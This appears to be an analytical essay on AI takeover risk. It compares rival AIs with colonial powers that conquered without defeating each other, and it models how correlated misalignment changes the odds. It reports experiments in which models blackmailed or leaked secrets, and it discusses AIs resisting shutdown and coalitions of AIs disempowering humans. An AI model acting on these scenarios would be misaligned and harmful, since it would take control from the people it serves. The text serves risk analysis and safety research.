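An AI can have good reasons to keep people alive without letting them decide anything. Thompson extends the argument about taxation to slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could take from them over time. They might live fairly well but would be disempowered. The AI would have no such reason to look after people who will never produce anything.

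People's share could also shrink without a war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% from a war and people can expect 4%. Both sides still prefer peace, but people might have to accept little more than 4%.

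Competition can give people some influence over how AIs rule them. Thompson notes that rulers have sometimes limited their own powers to encourage their subjects to invest. If an AI takes 40% of an output of 100, it gets 40. If it promises never to take more than 30% and people respond by producing 150, it gets 45. Nobody can enforce that promise under a single AI, but when there are rivals nearby, people can leave if the AI breaks its word.

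People who could move between territories run by AIs would have real but narrow influence. They might get lower taxes and better living conditions, but they would have no say in what the AIs did with the zinc or in whether the AIs kept needing people to produce it.

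## What colonial conquest by rival powers shows

European states fought each other for centuries without any of them conquering all the rest, yet in the same period they took power over most of the Americas and Africa and much of Asia. People who think rival AIs could overpower humanity often cite this history, because each empire had an advantage over the peoples it conquered but not over its European competitors.

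### How the comparison entered the debate

The comparison came up in the discussion of *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Wei Dai's 2019 post on AIs merging. Hanson had suggested that AIs' laws might also protect people. Kokotajlo replied that Native Americans could have reasoned the same way. They might have registered as a nation, signed treaties and relied on the balance of power between Europeans, and he thinks the result would have been disastrous.

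*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) mainly argues that a small force can conquer a large region with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning, but it also describes how divided the conquerors were. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. Francisco Pizarro fought other Spaniards while conquering Peru. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

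Kokotajlo says the conquerors were presumably united in the ways that mattered, but does not say which ways mattered. These differed greatly from one conquest to another.

### Mexico: local rivals supplied the army

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, in a region where the Aztec empire ruled several million people. According to Kokotajlo, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies by the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. The allies therefore made up about 99% of the attacking force. These numbers are rough, and much of the written record comes from the conquerors. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that they wanted to present the invasion as a just war.

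The city of Tlaxcala joined Cortés because it resented Aztec power. Other cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs, tried to remain neutral, or joined Cortés and later left. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a reader who cited the historian Matthew Restall pointed out that the peoples of the region were hostile to each other and were looking for allies. Many of them saw the Spaniards as useful allies in a war that was already under way. The Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, although the Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status.

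The conquest of Mexico is therefore weak evidence that powerful rivals unite against the weak, but better evidence that the weaker side may fail to unite. In the first version of the worked example, a lone AI loses to humans by 60 to 100, but it wins if slightly more than a fifth of human strength changes sides. A government losing a war might accept an AI's help for much the same reasons Tlaxcala accepted Cortés's.

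### Africa: rivals kept out of each other's way

In 1884 France and Germany, which had been at war as recently as 1871, planned a conference on central and west Africa. Craven's *Between law and history* (2015) traces the plan to a shared wish to limit British expansion. France was worried about Britain's position in Egypt, and Germany thought Britain was obstructing it in Cameroon and elsewhere. Delegates from 14 states met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 without consulting any Africans.

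Swanepoel (2025) explains in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884* that the delegates did not divide up the continent, contrary to what many people believe. European governments had already drawn many boundaries and drew many more afterwards. The conference required states to occupy land effectively before claiming it, but only on the coasts, most of which Europeans had already taken. Sybil Crowe, a historian whom Craven cites, thought this rule amounted to little more than a promise to tell the other powers about new acquisitions. The German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885* gives the conference more weight, describing it as a legal framework that sped up the partition, but also attributes the borders mostly to later deals between pairs of states.

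If Crowe is right, the conquerors needed very little from each other. France could conquer its part of west Africa without British troops as long as Britain did not defend the people who lived there, and Britain had no wish to. If each AI could likewise overpower the people in its own area, the AIs might need only a loose understanding about boundaries, not an enforceable treaty.

One critic of the comparison objects that colonial history is mostly competitors racing each other, with very little cooperation. That fairly describes much of the partition, but the race did not help Africans. The historian John MacKenzie, whom Swanepoel quotes, describes the powers as reacting less to events than to fears about what might happen next. A government that expected a rival to take a territory had a reason to take it first. MacKenzie also notes that African rulers made treaties and tried to manipulate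 the Europeans to get better results. They could sometimes find a European partner, but that partner usually wanted their land too.

The Congo shows most clearly that a conqueror need not be able to beat its rivals. King Leopold II of Belgium controlled a private body, the Association Internationale du Congo, that could not have fought any of the great powers. It still got the largest share of the Congo basin, though it gave France a valley north of the river in return for support elsewhere. Britain wanted free trade on the river, distrusted Portugal's claims and believed Leopold's promises. According to Swanepoel, Leopold also hid from his allies how rich the territory was. A fairly weak AI might gain control of people in a similar way if each of the stronger AIs preferred it to a more dangerous neighbour.

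The understanding between the powers did not last. In 1914 they went to war with each other, and Germany violated the neutrality that the Congo had declared under the Berlin agreement. Germany lost the war, and the victors divided its African colonies among themselves instead of granting them independence.

### China: rivals fought on one side

In the summer of 1900 the Boxers, a Chinese movement hostile to foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign embassies in Beijing with the support of the imperial court. Eight powers sent troops, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Japan and the United States. About 20,000 soldiers marched on Beijing and captured it in August. The powers had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, since their own diplomats were under siege. China's side was divided, because the governors of several southern provinces refused to fight and made their own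 arrangements with foreign consuls.

The victors made China pay 450 million taels of silver, which they shared, but they did not take over the country. Each wanted to trade with China and none wanted another to own it, so the imperial government survived. Russia used the crisis to occupy Manchuria, in the north-east, and in 1904 went to war with Japan over that region and Korea. The powers could unite for a short campaign with a limited aim while remaining enemies in almost everything else.

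China had also seen that one rival power's help against another might not protect its territory. In 1895 Russia, Germany and France forced Japan to return the Liaodong peninsula, which it had just won from China. Three years later Russia obtained a lease on the tip of the peninsula.

### Siam: a buffer between two empires

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British territory in Burma and Malaya and French territory in Indochina, yet it never became a colony. It is one of the best examples to support the hope that rivalry will protect people, but Jeshurun (1970), in *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam*, shows that the protection came late and was limited.

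In 1892 Siam asked Britain for a defensive treaty, and Britain refused. When French gunboats threatened Bangkok in July 1893, the foreign secretary, Lord Rosebery, also refused to send naval help. His officials had already advised Siam to give up land east of the Mekong river "and save the rest". Britain threatened France with war only when Rosebery believed France was about to annex two provinces near Bangkok. He did not want a French army on the frontier of British India, or French tariffs on a trade that Britain almost monopolised.

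Britain and France settled the matter in a declaration in January 1896, and an American ambassador's dispatch, *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*, includes the text. Each promised not to send forces into Siam's central river basins without the other's consent, to seek no exclusive privileges there, and to make no separate deal letting a third power do either. In *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, Lord Salisbury explained that Britain had chosen this area for its commercial value. Siam took no part in the negotiations, and neither power promised to defend it.

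Siam remained exposed outside the central area. In the 1904 *Declaration concerning Siam, Madagascar, and the New Hebrides* (UK Foreign Office, 1905), Britain and France confirmed their earlier promises and recognised British influence west of the central basin and French influence east of it. Siam ceded the two provinces near Bangkok to France in 1907 and its rights over four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

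Siam was helped by its diplomacy as well as its location. In 1894 a British diplomat reported rumours that a Siamese prince was negotiating for French protection. British officials may have suspected that the Siamese had planted such stories, but the report still alarmed them into reviewing their policy. Jeshurun counts Siam's thinly disguised threats among the reasons that Britain pressed France for a settlement. People in Thompson's model have the same kind of leverage when they can move to a rival's territory. Siam's threats worked because Britain believed that France would accept the offer, and because Britain would have lost something it valued.

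### Ethiopia: competitors sold the weapons

Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II got more practical help from European rivalry. *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook, describes how he made agreements with competing powers and bought arms from Russia, France, Germany, Britain and even Italy, which wanted his country. Weapons and Warfare estimates that his army may have had as many as 100,000 fairly modern rifles by 1896.

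Italy claimed that a treaty had made Ethiopia its protectorate, and Menelik disputed this. Italy appealed to other governments to keep weapons from him under an international agreement on the arms trade, according to a diplomatic document published by the US State Department. Menelik's army still defeated the Italians at Adwa on 1 March 1896, and Italy then recognised Ethiopia's sovereignty.

The other European powers did not fight for Ethiopia. Selling it rifles was profitable and let Italy's rivals obstruct Italy with little effort. The Ethiopians still had to organise an army that could use the rifles. African Arguments' *The Untold Story of the Battle of Adowa* contrasts Ethiopia with Dahomey in west Africa, whose rulers bought German cannons but did not train soldiers to use them well, and lost quickly to France.

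Menelik kept using the competition between Italy, Britain and France to his advantage, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. But in 1906 the three powers agreed on spheres of interest in Ethiopia. When Italy invaded again in 1935, Britain and France did little to stop it because they hoped to keep it as a partner against Germany. By 1941 Britain was at war with Italy, and British forces helped free Ethiopia. Ethiopia's interests had changed much less over those years than those of its possible helpers.

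### Where the comparison fits AIs and where it breaks down

These conquests show that an attacker can take power from others without being able to beat its rivals, but we can't use them to estimate how likely AIs are to do the same. By 1914 Ethiopia and Liberia were the only independent countries in Africa, so playing Europeans off against each other had failed almost everywhere on the continent. But the same few empires, with similar weapons and ambitions, were responsible for nearly all of those failures, so the failures are closer to one large example than to dozens of separate ones.

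Colonial rulers also needed the people they conquered. The Spanish in Mexico at first governed through local elites and relied on existing systems of tribute and forced labour, so they had a reason to keep people alive and sometimes to reward them. Early AIs might depend on human workers in the same way, but AIs with enough capable robots would not, so the comparison may be too hopeful on this point.

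The Europeans could divide territory partly because they shared diplomatic customs. They had embassies, a common form of treaty and long experience of bargaining with each other. AIs from competing companies may have no such history, though similar training could give them some shared customs. Siam could also take some part in European diplomacy by hiring European advisers and sending envoys to London and Paris. People may find it much harder to follow negotiations between AIs that exchange thousands of messages a minute.

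In the sixteenth century, orders from Europe took months to arrive, so men like Cortés could start a conquest before their superiors or rivals could react. By the 1890s governments had the telegraph, and Britain's quick response to the threat near Bangkok shows that faster news can help the weaker side when a rival already wants to intervene. AIs could learn of a rival's attack within seconds, early enough to join it or try to stop it.

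Hanson's more basic objection is that people build AIs and employ them inside human society, whereas European empires arrived from outside. Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, that cannot be invaded from the sea. Its people hire Europeans as workers but refuse to learn European science. After three centuries the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the islanders would be foolish to expect to stay in charge merely because the Europeans began as their employees. The story is a fair warning about gradual dependence, but the islanders in it cannot choose what their workers want, whereas developers have at least some influence over their AIs' goals.

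That influence could also produce aligned AIs, which would defend people for their own sake. Such defenders hardly existed in the colonial cases. Britain protected part of Siam to serve its own trade and secure its Indian frontier, and abandoned the rest when those interests allowed. If several of the strongest AIs were aligned, the colonial record would be a poor guide to what they would do. If none were, people would be in a position more like Siam's, or worse. Menelik's rifles worked for whoever held them, but an AI that supplied people with advanced weapons might keep the ability to switch those weapons off.

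Most colonies in Africa and Asia later regained their independence. The Second World War had exhausted the European empires, and the United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to oppose them. The colonised peoples also far outnumbered their rulers and could learn anything the rulers knew, including how to organise parties, strikes and armies. People might not be able to catch up in the same way with AIs that kept improving. Independence did much less for native peoples where settlers had become the majority, as in North America and Australia. AIs that can copy themselves and build their own workforce would be more like those settlers than like a few thousand officials governing a colony.

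## How much the lower bar changes the odds of takeover

Simple calculations can show how much the risk of an AI takeover depends on whether an AI has to beat every rival or only humanity, and which facts about AIs matter most to the answer. Neither colonial history nor any other record can supply a probability for a takeover.

### One AI or many, if a tenth are aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that many AIs are safer than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, people have roughly a 10% chance of being safe, because their safety depends on that AI's goals. If a large number of superintelligences survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would do better in the second case, as long as the aligned AIs form a "critical mass".

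The result depends heavily on the size of the critical mass, which is left unspecified. The table shows the probability that enough AIs are aligned if each independently has a 10% chance of being aligned.

| Share of AIs that must be aligned | One AI | Five AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 41% | 98% |
| At least 20% | 10% | 41% | 0.2% |
| More than half | 10% | 0.9% | Almost 0 |

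Among 100 AIs, the number of aligned ones will usually be close to ten. Humanity is almost certainly safe if five are enough to protect people, but almost certainly not safe if it takes 20. In that second case, a single AI would have been a better gamble.

A tenth of the AIs could hold off the misaligned nine-tenths only if each unit of defending strength stopped nine units of attacking strength. If half of the misaligned AIs stood aside, each unit would still have to stop four and a half. Even that is a high ratio, although selfish rivals might also help to stop an attack. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument for having many AIs only if defence is much easier than attack or most misaligned AIs have reasons not to attack people.

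Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could become casualties of a long conflict between AIs, and concede that if such conflicts were likely enough, a single gamble on one AI might be safer. Suppose a world of many AIs has a 2% chance each year of a war that permanently disempowers humanity. The accumulated risk would take about 114 years to pass 90%, which is the risk from the single AI in the thought experiment. But if the single AI had only a 10% chance of being misaligned, the world of many AIs would become the riskier choice in the sixth year.

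### Five AIs with a 10% chance of being misaligned

In the thought experiment, five AIs each have a 10% chance of being misaligned, and if enough of them are misaligned, they always attack and always win. All the inputs are invented. The earlier example of a shared flaw reverses the thought experiment's odds.

The table varies how many misaligned AIs are "enough" and how much of the risk comes from a shared cause that would make all five AIs misaligned together. Each AI has a 10% chance of being misaligned in every column.

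| Misaligned AIs needed for a takeover | No shared cause | A tenth of the risk is shared | Half is shared | All is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 39% | 28% | 10% |
| Two | 8.1% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Three | 0.9% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| Five | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10% |

If one misaligned AI is enough for a takeover, five independent AIs are four times as dangerous as one, because all five have to be aligned for people to be safe. A shared cause of misalignment reduces that risk, since five AIs that succeed or fail together are only as dangerous as one. If a takeover needs several misaligned AIs, independence protects people very well, but even a small shared cause undoes much of that protection. When all five must be misaligned, moving a tenth of the risk to a shared cause makes a takeover about a thousand times as likely.

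#### Adding the chance of a single winner

These figures assume that no AI has an advantage over all its rivals. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one AI outstrips the others and can do as it likes, and a 70% chance that the five remain evenly matched. If a takeover required beating every rival, only that dominant AI would be a danger, and the risk would be 30% of 10%, or 3%. If a takeover required beating only humanity, the case with five evenly matched AIs would add to that risk.

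| Assumption about the five AIs | Risk if there is no single winner | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned AI is enough | 41% | 32% |
| All share one common cause | 10% | 10% |
| It takes two, which fail independently | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| It takes three, which fail independently | 0.9% | 3.6% |

The lower bar makes a takeover more than ten times as likely in the top row but raises the risk by only a fifth in the bottom row. Most of this difference comes from how many misaligned AIs a takeover requires and whether the AIs fail together.

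The 30% chance of a single winner matters less, and raising it can increase or decrease the total. If it were 50%, the total would fall to 25% when one misaligned AI is enough and rise to 5.4% when three are needed. With one common cause of misalignment, the total would stay at 10%, because people face the same single risk whether or not one AI beats the rest.

The assumption that misaligned AIs always attack and win makes every total too high. If each independently had a 50% chance of attacking and winning, the 41% total would fall to 23%, and the risk from a single winner from 3% to 1.5%.

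The odds also depend heavily on how likely each AI is to be misaligned. At 30% instead of 10%, five independent AIs have a 16% chance of including at least three misaligned ones, which is still less than the 30% risk from one AI. Above 50%, five AIs are riskier than one, so letting the majority decide protects people only if most AIs are likely to be aligned. At the 90% in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, the chance that at least three of the five are misaligned is 99%.

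### Do AIs from different companies fail together?

Nobody has measured how strongly misalignment in one company's AI predicts misalignment in another's. Researchers have measured whether different models make the same mistakes, which is easier.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly reports that models become more alike as they become more capable. If this trend continues, the AIs most able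 to threaten people may also be the least independent of each other.

Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about real events to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Spiro suggests three possible causes: overlapping training text from the internet, similar methods for making models helpful, and similar basic designs. The models in this study, such as GPT-4o, are now well behind the best ones.

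#### How many independent AIs is that?

A standard formula turns a correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. For *N* models whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, it is:

Effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

By this formula, Spiro's three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to small open-weight models answering questions about common misconceptions. Ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A mixture of four model families, with an average correlation of 0.40 between families, would raise this to about 2.2. Adding more models at that correlation would hardly help, because the effective number of forecasters cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, or 2.5.

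Developers often finish training a model by showing it pairs of answers and rewarding it for producing the kind people prefer. Begin and colleagues also found that, in one family of models, this step raised the correlation between errors from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Companies use this training partly to make models behave well, so a standard alignment method may also be making their failures more alike.

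If misalignment in the five-AI example had the same correlation of 0.40, slightly less than half of the risk would come from a shared cause. The chance of at least three misaligned AIs would then be about 4.4%, five times the figure for independent AIs. But a wrong answer to a trivia question is very different from a hostile goal, so the real correlation could be much higher or lower.

#### Hard questions or shared flaws?

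Models might make the same mistakes because some questions are hard, rather than because the models are alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data like those of Kim and colleagues and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

This doesn't show that the models are independent. Jo and colleagues had to infer how hard each question was from how many models got it wrong, so a flaw that nearly all the models share would look like a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated. The correlation appeared once they added models from other companies for comparison. They could not tell from the data which explanation was right.

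The reason several AIs are misaligned makes little difference to the risk of a takeover. If aligning a very capable AI is hard, several companies may fail at it without copying each other's mistakes, and people will still face several misaligned AIs. The reason matters more for prevention. Using a variety of methods should help against a flaw in one popular method, but it will help less if the problem defeats every method.

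#### Faults that pass from model to model

Developers often train one model on text that another has written, so faults can pass from the second model to the first. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes how this can happen even when the text looks harmless. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and have it write sequences of numbers. They remove anything that refers to owls, then train a "student" model on the rest. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that behavioural traits can pass to a student through hidden signals in such data.

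In these experiments, the student and teacher start as the same model, so the finding is weak evidence about companies that build their models from scratch. It is more worrying when many developers adapt one open-weight model and train their versions on each other's output, because checking that output for signs of a bad trait might not keep the trait out.

#### Harmful behaviour and safety methods

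The closest evidence on misalignment itself comes from Anthropic's experiments on "agentic misalignment", which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces in part. Anthropic put models in invented situations where something stood in the way of their goals. Models from every major provider it tested sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmail or leaking company secrets. Anthropic knew of no such cases outside experiments at the time. The experiments show that models across the industry can fail in the same way, but not how often several companies' models would fail in the same real situation.

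Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked when safety methods would fail. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing and all must fail for a disaster to occur, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent, and 10% when the methods always fail together. Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses, though with notable differences. Two of the conditions are a sudden jump in AI capability and developers' unwillingness to accept the extra cost or weaker performance that safety may require. Competing companies could easily face both at once.

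This evidence makes full independence the least believable assumption in the table of five AIs. It does not support the opposite extreme either, because models from different families differ, and so do the methods for making them safe.

### Published estimates

Few published estimates separate a takeover by one AI from a takeover by many. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from 2021, is an early exception. The researchers surveyed assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how likely various scenarios were to be the cause. On average, they gave 16% to a single superintelligence and about twice as much, 34%, to Christiano's two accounts of failure, which involve many AIs. War, misuse and other causes made up the rest. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers answered before ChatGPT existed and before several companies were competing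 closely to build the most advanced AI.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have since estimated the chance of a single winner. The question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) stood at 50% with 54 forecasters, whose estimates varied widely, and later at 33% with 59. The invented 30% in the example is close to the later figure. But a singleton need not be an AI or hostile to people, so neither figure is an estimate of takeover by one AI. The question will not resolve until 2050, so forecasters have little reason to update their answers.

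*outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* gives one forecaster's view that somebody is more likely to attempt a unipolar outcome, with a single winner, than a multipolar one, and that the unipolar attempt is more likely to end in an existential catastrophe, because of careless safety work and possible misuse. This view is about attempts, many of which might fail, and it includes catastrophes that people cause deliberately.

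Larger surveys usually ask for one overall figure. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared estimates from 1,321 AI researchers, surveyed in 2023, with estimates from 241 language models. Both groups estimated how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. The models' median was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

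Kauk also prompted the models for the most likely cause. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of their answers and competitive pressure for 10%. Loss of control could involve one AI or many, so the answers do not show whether they assume an AI must beat every rival or only humanity.

The models' agreement is not evidence that the risk is 10%. The models come from 33 developers, but Kauk thinks their estimates probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts. Newer models' estimates are even closer together than those of older models. People who ask several AIs how dangerous AI is may get much the same answer each time and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

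### Which precautions address which bar

The five-AI example can also show what different precautions would achieve. The table starts from the total risks above and changes one input at a time.

| Change | One misaligned AI is enough | It takes three, which fail independently | One common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 32% | 3.6% | 10% |
| A single winner is less likely (10% instead of 30%) | 38% | 1.8% | 10% |
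| A takeover needs one more misaligned AI | 8.7% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Each AI is half as likely to be misaligned | 17% | 1.6% | 5% |

Only better alignment lowers the risk in every column. Preventing a monopoly halves the risk if a takeover requires three misaligned AIs, but increases it if one is enough, because people face five dangerous AIs more often when there is no monopoly.

#### Preventing a monopoly

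The best-known proposal for preventing a monopoly is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that states will sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain complete dominance through AI. A state might corrupt a rival's training run with a covert cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. Since every state knows this, none should dare try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they suggest that states make clear in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres far from cities, and let others see what happens inside them.

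When states act to stop rivals from pulling ahead in AI, they mainly make it harder for one AI to gain an advantage over all the others. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect states to act against a project that seems likely to lose control of its AI, which could make people safer from an AI that needs only an advantage over humanity. But if all the leading AIs improve at the same pace, a state that watches for a rival pulling ahead may see nothing alarming, even if each AI becomes able to overpower humanity.

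Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to compete by adopting AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrating AI into military command. Strong armed forces on several sides make a monopoly harder to achieve. But if AIs run those forces, a misaligned AI has less to overcome before it can take power from people. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the need for meaningful human control over military AI, but the risk depends heavily on whether states would keep that control when a rival's faster, less supervised system seemed to be winning.

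#### Making humanity harder to overpower

Keeping power stations, weapons and other essential systems under human control raises the number of misaligned AIs that a takeover needs. So does preventing any one AI from controlling every data centre. In the example, raising the number from one to two cuts the total risk from 32% to 8.7%, which is a bigger reduction than halving each AI's chance of being misaligned would achieve. Raising the number doesn't help if a common cause makes all five AIs misaligned, unless people could resist all five.

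Diversity of design deals with the common cause, and there is some evidence that researchers can increase that diversity. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) aims to train models that are individually accurate but seldom wrong together. This is possible in principle because many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about particular cases. Begin and colleagues reduced the correlation between errors from about 0.6 to 0.44 just by giving copies of the same model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. Mixing two model families reduced it to 0.40.

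Dung and Mai suggest prioritizing safety methods that are unlikely to fail together with the ones already in use, even if the added methods are less reliable on their own. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if the usual training produced AIs that resist shutdown, developers could switch to a method less likely to produce such AIs.

In the example, diverse designs help only if people can survive an attack by a single misaligned AI. If they can't, making the designs independent raises the chance of takeover from 10% to 32%. If a takeover requires three misaligned AIs, the same change lowers the chance from 10% to 3.6%. Human control of essential systems and diversity of design therefore work much better together than separately.

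Limiting communication between AIs helps guard against coalitions, but not against separate attacks that happen to coincide. AIs may also need less communication than people to settle on the same plan. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models' choices were much more alike than people's, even when nothing rewarded them for matching. That finding concerns copies of the same model, so it provides little evidence about coalitions between competitors.

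### Should many developers have powerful AI?

Spreading AI among more developers makes a single winner less likely, but it also changes how many AIs might be misaligned. The next table again gives each AI an independent 10% chance of being misaligned and leaves out the possibility of a single winner.

| Misaligned AIs needed for a takeover | 5 AIs | 10 AIs | 20 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 65% | 88% |
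| Three | 0.9% | 7% | 32% |
| More than half | 0.9% | 0.01% | Almost 0 |

If developers divide a fixed amount of computing power among more AIs, each AI is weaker, and a takeover needs more of them. This case is closest to the bottom row, where spreading AI makes people much safer. If spreading AI instead adds AIs as strong as the existing ones, three may still be enough to overpower human institutions, unless the new aligned AIs help defend those institutions. Without that help, going from five AIs to 20 raises the risk from under 1% to about a third.

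#### The case for spreading AI

If only one developer had a powerful AI, one mistake could make it lose control of that AI, and nobody else would have an AI able to stop it. Several developers might notice faults in each other's systems and could try different approaches to alignment.

A single developer might also succeed and then abuse its position. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, note that an aligned AI does what its operators want, even if that is to rule everyone else. A small group with a near-monopoly on aligned AI could have far more power than any present technology offers, and they doubt that anybody can be trusted with it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a central authority could permanently impose values that much of the world rejects. Neither outcome would count as an AI takeover, because people would still be in charge.

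#### The case against

With more developers, there are also more people who could misuse an AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that if several people each control a very powerful AI, any of them might try to subjugate the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips and protecting the files that contain a trained model. Both measures are easier when fewer organisations have the chips and the models.

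Competition may also lead developers to take less care. Suppose a single careful developer has a 10% chance of building a misaligned AI, while five developers in a race each have a higher chance. If a takeover needs three misaligned AIs and their faults are independent, the five are safer than the single developer as long as each one's chance is below about 25%. But if all five would fail for the same reason, any increase above 10% makes them more dangerous than the single developer.

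The case for spreading AI is stronger the easier it is to defend against attack and the less competitors copy each other's methods. The evidence on shared errors suggests, though not decisively, that competitors' methods are similar, which weakens the case. Whether attack or defence is easier between advanced AIs is still unknown.

#### Many owners, one design

The number of developers can be a poor guide to the number of independent AIs. CFG's *advanced ai possible futures*, a set of AI scenarios, describes open-weight models as a way to prevent the concentration of power that requires strong defences against misuse. If a thousand companies each run a copy of the same open-weight model, no single company can control them all, and each can switch off its own copy. But the copies share the same hidden flaws, so people could still have only one chance to get the model's goals right.
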